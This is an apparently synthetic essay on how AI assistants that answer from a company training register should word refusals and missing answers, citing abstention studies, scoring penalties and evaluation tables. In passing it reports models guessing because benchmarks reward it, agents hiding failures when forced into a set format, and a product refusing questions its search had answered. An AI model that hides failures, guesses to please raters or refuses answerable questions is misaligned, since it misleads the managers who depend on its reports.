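CARMIN's replies also included explanations of restrictions that had removed answers. In one example, a traveller who refuses United flights of more than an hour asks for flights that serve breakfast. A breakfast flight must leave before nine and land after ten, so it always lasts more than an hour, and the system leaves out United. The traveller may not see the connection, so the reply includes that rule. An assistant that limits every lookup to the manager's own site should disclose that limit for the same reason.

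### Fixed messages, and two reasons not to answer

A product can use fixed messages instead. Copilot's standard message about data-loss-prevention policies works well because it has only one cause. Copilot Studio's prepared response for questions it doesn't recognise is less informative, because a user who gets it can't tell whether to reword the question or look somewhere else.

Software can count messages with fixed wording, and the model has no chance to add a false explanation. A company could keep both advantages by writing one message for each cause of a missing answer, with blanks for the source, scope and date.

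Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, separates two reasons for not answering. If the knowledge base doesn't cover the topic, the system should abstain. If the user has left out a detail they could supply, the system should ask for it. In Baidya's example, an employee with fourteen months of service asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the right rule and replies that employees are entitled after two years of service, without asking how long this employee has worked there.

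Baidya measures how incomplete a question is by counting the details that an answer requires:

incompleteness = missing details / (known details + missing details)

A question with two known details and one missing scores one-third, whether the user could easily supply the missing detail or nobody knows it. The system therefore can't use the score alone to decide whether to ask or abstain, and needs to judge separately whether the user can supply the detail.

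Baidya trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to make this judgement, using 9,000 examples, and tested it on 5,218. The trained model abstained on 58.1% of the questions where it should have, up from 13.3% for the best of three retrieval systems without this training. Its average score across the three actions (macro F1) rose from 35.3% to 55.6%. Better retrieval alone didn't help. The rate of unsupported answers was 42.7% for a basic system and 51.7% for one with improved search and a self-check. Baidya concludes that only training can teach a model when not to answer. Results from three retrieval systems are weak evidence for that, and in DeclineCraft a prompt alone more than doubled one small model's abstention rate.

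The register assistant should also be able to ask a clarifying question, for instance when the company employs two people called Dana. But PassiveQA's "abstain" would cover five of the six replies above, all except the justified no. A manager who received it would conclude that rewording her question won't help, which is false if the search failed.

### How people react to a refusal

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with AI replies. Some replies were correct, some were false, and, depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals. Half of the groups with refusals saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a close variant. The other half also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. The table shows average satisfaction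 with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Two refusals in 18 | Four refusals in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| With a reason | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the improvement was not statistically significant when they were frequent. Participants in every group were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals also didn't increase trust in the system's other answers, which people rated no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

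These results measure satisfaction more than usefulness. The questions came from a benchmark, so a false answer had no consequences for the participants, and the reasons they were given didn't include a next step. A manager who sends an untrained person to work because of a false answer will soon be less satisfied with it. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on users' preferences may reward guessing, and a company that judges its assistant by star ratings runs the same risk.

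*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments in which wording also mattered. Wester and colleagues found that people rated bare denials as more frustrating and less useful than refusals that gave a reason or redirected them. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure, but..." can reduce overreliance and improve accuracy, though the manager still can't tell from such a phrase why the assistant is unsure.

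Karnatak and colleagues also studied how professionals used AVA, an assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports. When its evidence is too thin or contradictory, AVA replies "I don't know", briefly explains why and suggests another way to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the study. At first the collection held about 50 reports, and AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. After the collection grew to over 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate stayed below 10%.

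In 20 interviews, most participants welcomed the refusals. One said "I don't know" was "half of the answer to what I am looking for". Another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A third found the phrase rude and wanted the assistant to ask "do you mean?" instead. Everyone used the same version, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed. People who agree to an interview may also like a product more than those who stopped using it.

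Several participants took a refusal as a sign of a gap in research. That inference is risky because a refusal reflects only one system's evidence. In June 2025, the answer to a question AVA refused could easily have been in one of the thousands of reports nobody had loaded yet. A refusal that stated the collection's size and date would have warned them.

Refusals can also change how people treat the advice they get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. In one group, the AI always gave advice. In the other, participants learned that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions it replied "No advice available." The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups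 received advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident participants may be due to chance. The two changes almost cancel out when weighted by group size, so an average over all participants would have hidden both.

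The rise among confident participants may have another explanation. On the two decisions where one group saw no advice, the other group's AI recommended a different good option, whatever the participant had chosen. People who had already chosen well may have found that irritating and stopped listening to the AI. The refusals were also random, not caused by the stated policy, and participants had no way to discover this.

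### Explanations that nobody checks

In the answerability part of their study, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues tested whether people notice when a system should have reported that it found no answer. They wrote four versions of the answer to each of ten questions. Two were correct, one with a valid source and one without a source. The other two contained errors, one with a source that didn't support the answer and one without a source. One false answer recommended hiking in Spain's Penedès region and tasting its Malbec, a wine the region doesn't produce.

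In one study, 96 online workers each rated ten answers. Neither the errors nor the missing and irrelevant sources significantly affected how correct the workers thought the answers were or how confident they felt. So the manager probably won't notice when an assistant covers a gap with a fluent answer, and the system has to report that the answer is missing.

A related experiment suggests that people don't check such reports either. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) added three kinds of explanation to answers: the source, the system's confidence and a note on the answer's limitations. Some explanations were accurate, while others had a source that didn't support the answer, a reversed confidence score or an irrelevant limitation. The researchers divided 160 participants among ten versions, two of which had no explanations.

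Participants noticed when the confidence score didn't fit, but they didn't detect the irrelevant limitations, and none mentioned in their comments that a source failed to support its answer. They rated answers as most useful when there were no explanations. The researchers suggest that explanations take effort to read or make people more critical. Making people more critical would be good for the manager, even if it lowers the rating. The study left out cases where the system finds no answer, so it gives only indirect evidence about the six replies.

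### What a fuller reply costs

The most visible drawback is length. The replies in the table run to about 40 words at most and take some ten seconds to read. That is far less time than an unnecessary phone call to Cardiff takes, but a manager who checks 50 people in a morning will stop reading after the third reply. For a batch of lookups, the assistant could state the register's coverage once at the top and then list only the exceptions. For a single question, it should put the verdict and the next step first and let the manager expand the rest.

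**False precision** is harder to see. "Complete for Leeds since January 2021" sounds verified, but it may come from a manual written before the Leeds office changed its software. Since participants in the explanation study missed irrelevant limitations, the manager is unlikely to catch a wrong coverage statement. The assistant can reduce the risk by naming who declared the register complete and when. If nobody has done so, "I don't know whether the register is complete" is a better reply than an estimate such as "95% complete", which may average a thorough site with one that keeps no records.

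**A reply can also reveal that a restricted record exists**, which is why PostgreSQL hides such rows silently. The assistant can be more open than that if it words every empty result for an account with restricted access the same way, whether or not it has hidden a row. For example, it could say, "I found no row for Dana among those your account can see. Your account can't see every row."

This protects Dana, but the manager can never get a justified "no" from that account, however complete the register is. If the manager needs one to do her job, the company could give her a separate check that returns only whether each person holds a valid certificate. Deliberately disclosing that one fact about everyone is better than accidentally revealing that confidential rows exist.

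### When an answer is worth the risk

To find out whether an assistant gives good replies, a company has to score them. The canary study by Do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, took away k points for a wrong one and gave 0 for declining. If the assistant has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p − k(1 − p)

Declining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p − k(1 − p) is at least 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + k) ≥ k, and therefore

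p ≥ k / (k + 1)

The researchers set k at 4, so an assistant should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. With k at 0, any guess is worth making.

This rule is based on the analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), which derives the penalty, t/(1 − t), from the confidence threshold t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and 90% requires 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them teaches it to guess. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which an honest "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer with invented details.

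Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, as some school exams do with their penalty for wrong answers. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may differ only in the penalty they assume. In contrast, do Rosario and colleagues didn't disclose their threshold to the products, because they wanted to measure how each one behaves as sold. A company choosing a product should also withhold the threshold, but a developer comparing models would do better to state it.

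When records are missing, the rule can reward a "no" that the source doesn't justify, because it tests only whether the assistant is right often enough. In the company whose register captures 95% of completed courses, "no" is right for 69% of people without a row. At k = 4 it scores 0.69 − 4 × 0.31, or about −0.55 per person, so the rule correctly discourages it. But with the list that names only five of ten fire wardens, "no" is right for 99.5% of the people who aren't on it and scores about 0.97, so the rule rewards it even though the list omits half the wardens.

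Do Rosario and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which counts any answer to a canary as wrong even if it is true. That choice affected the ranking. From their totals one can work out the scores without it:

| Product | Score as published, k = 4 | Without the canary rule, k = 4 | Without the canary rule, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.929 |
| Google Gemini | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.938 |
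| CustomGPT.ai | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.844 |

The canary rule accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's lead over Gemini at a penalty of k = 4. OpenAI comes first at every published penalty from 1 to 9, but at k = 1 only because of that rule. The rule suits a buyer who wants an assistant that stays within its documents, but someone who is happy to get true answers from memory would rank the products differently.

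### Why one "abstain" label is too coarse

Scoring every refusal 0 also hides differences between refusals. In the researchers' pilot runs, a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures were refusals to answer questions even though the search had found the answers. Such a refusal scores 0, the same as a refusal to guess at a canary. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but defend them as better than only the first two.

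For an assistant that answers from a register, the missing categories can reverse the result. Suppose a test has 100 questions. The source contains answers to 40 and justifies answering "no" to another 20. A further 20 have public answers that are not in the source, and the last 20 are open questions. All the assistants compared below answer the first 40 correctly and differ only on the other 60. A benchmark with a single "abstain" label counts declining as the correct response to all 60, because no record in the source contains the answer.

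| Reply to the other 60 questions | Score with one "abstain" label | Score by reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" every time | 100 | 60 at most |
| "No" every time | 40 | 60 |
| The justified "no" for 20, and the right reason for declining the other 40 | 80 | 100 |

With one label, the best assistant loses 20 points for its 20 justified noes, and the assistant that never uses the register's completeness gets a perfect score. If an evaluator applied the canary rule to those noes at k = 4, the best assistant would lose 80 points instead.

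If evaluators score the reason given for a missing answer, "I don't know" can match at most one of the three cases. A generous evaluator might read it as "not in the source" and give 20 points, for a total of 60. A strict evaluator would give none, for a total of 40.

But the second column is also flawed, because an assistant that always answers "no" gets 60 too, although 40 of its noes are unjustified. Counting correct reasons isn't enough, because some mistakes do much more harm than others.

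### The full table

An evaluator can see those mistakes by printing a table of the true case against the reported one. Here is an invented result for the same 100 questions, assuming that all 35 answers in the first row are correct:

| True case | Answered | "No" | "Not in the source" | "Nobody knows" | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the source (40) | **35** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
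| Justified no (20) | 0 | **12** | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Public, but not in the source (20) | 4 | 3 | **10** | 1 | 2 |
| Open question (20) | 1 | 2 | 6 | **9** | 2 |

The bold figures add up to 66 correct reports. In the second row, the assistant failed to give a justified "no" in 8 of 20 cases, which is under-closure. In the "No" column, 6 of its 18 noes were unjustified. The manager would care most about that column because it is the only one she acts on without checking further.

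To turn the table into one number, the evaluator has to put a price on each kind of error. One reasonable set of prices is:

- 1 point for a correct report
- 0 for a reply that is true but incomplete, such as "I don't know", or "not in the source" for an open question
- −1 for a false reason, such as "nobody knows" for a public fact
- −4 for an unsupported answer or an unjustified "no"

The hypothetical assistant earns 66 points, loses 3 for false reasons and loses 44 for its 5 unsupported answers and 6 unjustified "no" answers, for a total of 19. The assistant that answers 40 questions and says "I don't know" to the rest scores 40, so by this scoring the company would be better off with the less informative one. Replacing the first assistant's 11 overconfident replies with "I don't know" would raise its score to 63, which is most of the improvement available to it.

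The penalties are a matter of judgement, and another company might choose different ones. A wrong "no" about training wastes half a day on a course, but a wrong "yes" may put an untrained person in charge of an evacuation, so a safety manager might set the penalty for a wrong "yes" at 99 and accept "yes" only at 99% confidence or higher. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and its users, but a company testing one assistant on one register knows what the application is and who uses it.

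The table should also include rows for failed searches and failed tools. The evaluator can create a failed search by removing a passage from the search index, and a failed tool by cutting its connection. When a text search finds nothing, the evaluator should accept "I didn't find this, but it may be there" whether or not the collection contains the answer, because the assistant has the same evidence in both cases.

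Paired items make the table harder to game. CROWN-QA measures paired sensitivity for two answers, and the evaluator can extend this to the whole set of reasons. Some pairs would differ in whether the register is complete, and others in whether the connection works.

Every result should be reported with the scores of assistants that always give the same reply, because those scores depend on the mix of questions. If 50 of the 60 unanswered questions had a justified "no", an assistant that always answered "no" would score 90 out of 100 when graded by reason.

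### Who reads the replies

When there are thousands of replies, a language model usually decides which column each one belongs in. Automated judges can be very consistent when judging whether short answers are correct. Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all agreed in 98.9% of cases. To check for favouritism, they counted how often the OpenAI judge's vote decided a grade in favour of an OpenAI product, and found one case in 544. They didn't report the same check for the Google judge, which was the same model as the Google product under test.

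Small faults can still affect a comparison. One judge missed 815 of the 11,080 gradings because of a usage limit. When the researchers added its votes later, 12 grades changed, 10 in favour of the researchers' own product. In an earlier trial, the program that separated answers from refusals failed without warning, and its fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer. The researchers found this fault by testing the whole process on 107 difficult questions before the main run.

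Agreement on whether an answer is correct doesn't guarantee agreement on the reason for it. The three judges only had to compare a short answer with a reference, but a judge filling in the table must distinguish "the register has no row" from "Dana hasn't trained", and a "no" for Leeds only from a "no" for every site. On less clear-cut tasks, single judges have agreed with people less often, 88% of the time in *AbstentionBench* and 76% in MIRAGE-Bench.

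Even a fairly accurate judge can miscount a rare category. Suppose 100 replies include 90 reports of a gap and 10 of a failed tool, and the judge mislabels 10% of each kind as the other. It will label 18 replies as tool failures, but 9 of them will be reports of a gap. The evaluator would conclude that the assistant reports tool failures almost twice as often as it does.

The company can avoid much of this by having the assistant choose its reason from a fixed list and enter the scope and date in separate fields. Ordinary software can then compare all three with the correct values. The list must include "couldn't check", since agents in the study by Guo and colleagues hid more failures when they had to fit their answer into a set format. A correctly structured reply can still give the wrong reason. Baidya's trained model produced correctly structured output in all 5,218 tests, but its macro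 F1 was only 55.6%. The evaluator still has to read some replies, because the text the manager sees may not match the fields. The 18 noes in the invented table would be a good place to start.
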